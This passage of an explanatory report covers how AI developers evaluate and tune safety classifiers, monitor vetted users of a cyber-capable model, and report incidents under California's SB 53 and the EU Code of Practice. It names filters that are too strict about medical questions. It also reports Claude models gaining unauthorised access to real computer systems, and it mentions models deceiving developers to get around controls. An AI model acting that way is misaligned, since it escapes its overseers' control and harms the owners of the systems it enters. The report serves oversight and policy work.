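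A rule may still catch harmful requests even if reviewers find none in a sample of its flags. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen flags and find nothing harmful. By the same 3/n calculation, up to 1% of the rule's flags could still be correct. If the rule produces 100,000 flags a month, removing it could let through as many as 1,000 harmful requests a month. That might be acceptable for low-risk security questions, but not for requests for instructions for making a weapon.

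A developer can reduce the uncertainty by running a new classifier in the background before letting it block anything, as Anthropic did for a month with its probe-based system. Staff then review only the conversations on which the old and new classifiers disagree, such as those the old one blocked and the new one would allow.

A developer may need to loosen and tighten its safeguards at the same time, because a filter can be too strict about questions on blood tests and still too weak to stop a determined attacker. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic relaxed its filters for medical questions and defensive coding, but also found its classifiers too weak for its next models.

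OpenAI plans to let vetted defenders do more advanced work with Astra as the company's verification and monitoring improve. Careful records of how the first users behave would help it decide when to allow this. But people who know that OpenAI has vetted them and is watching closely may behave better than the larger groups it admits later.

### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Companies choose which cases to put in their threat reports, but incident-reporting laws require them to disclose some failures. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

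A government that receives reports from several developers can notice when the same technique works against all of them. However, the legal definitions of a reportable incident leave out many useful cases. SB 53 covers death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It would normally not cover a jailbreak that a company fixes before anyone gets hurt. It probably would not cover the alert that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, either.

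Developers still disclose most near misses voluntarily. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and later said it planned to have METR review them independently. Disclosures like this can improve tests at other organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, based its supply-chain test for Astra on models' attacks on real open-source projects.
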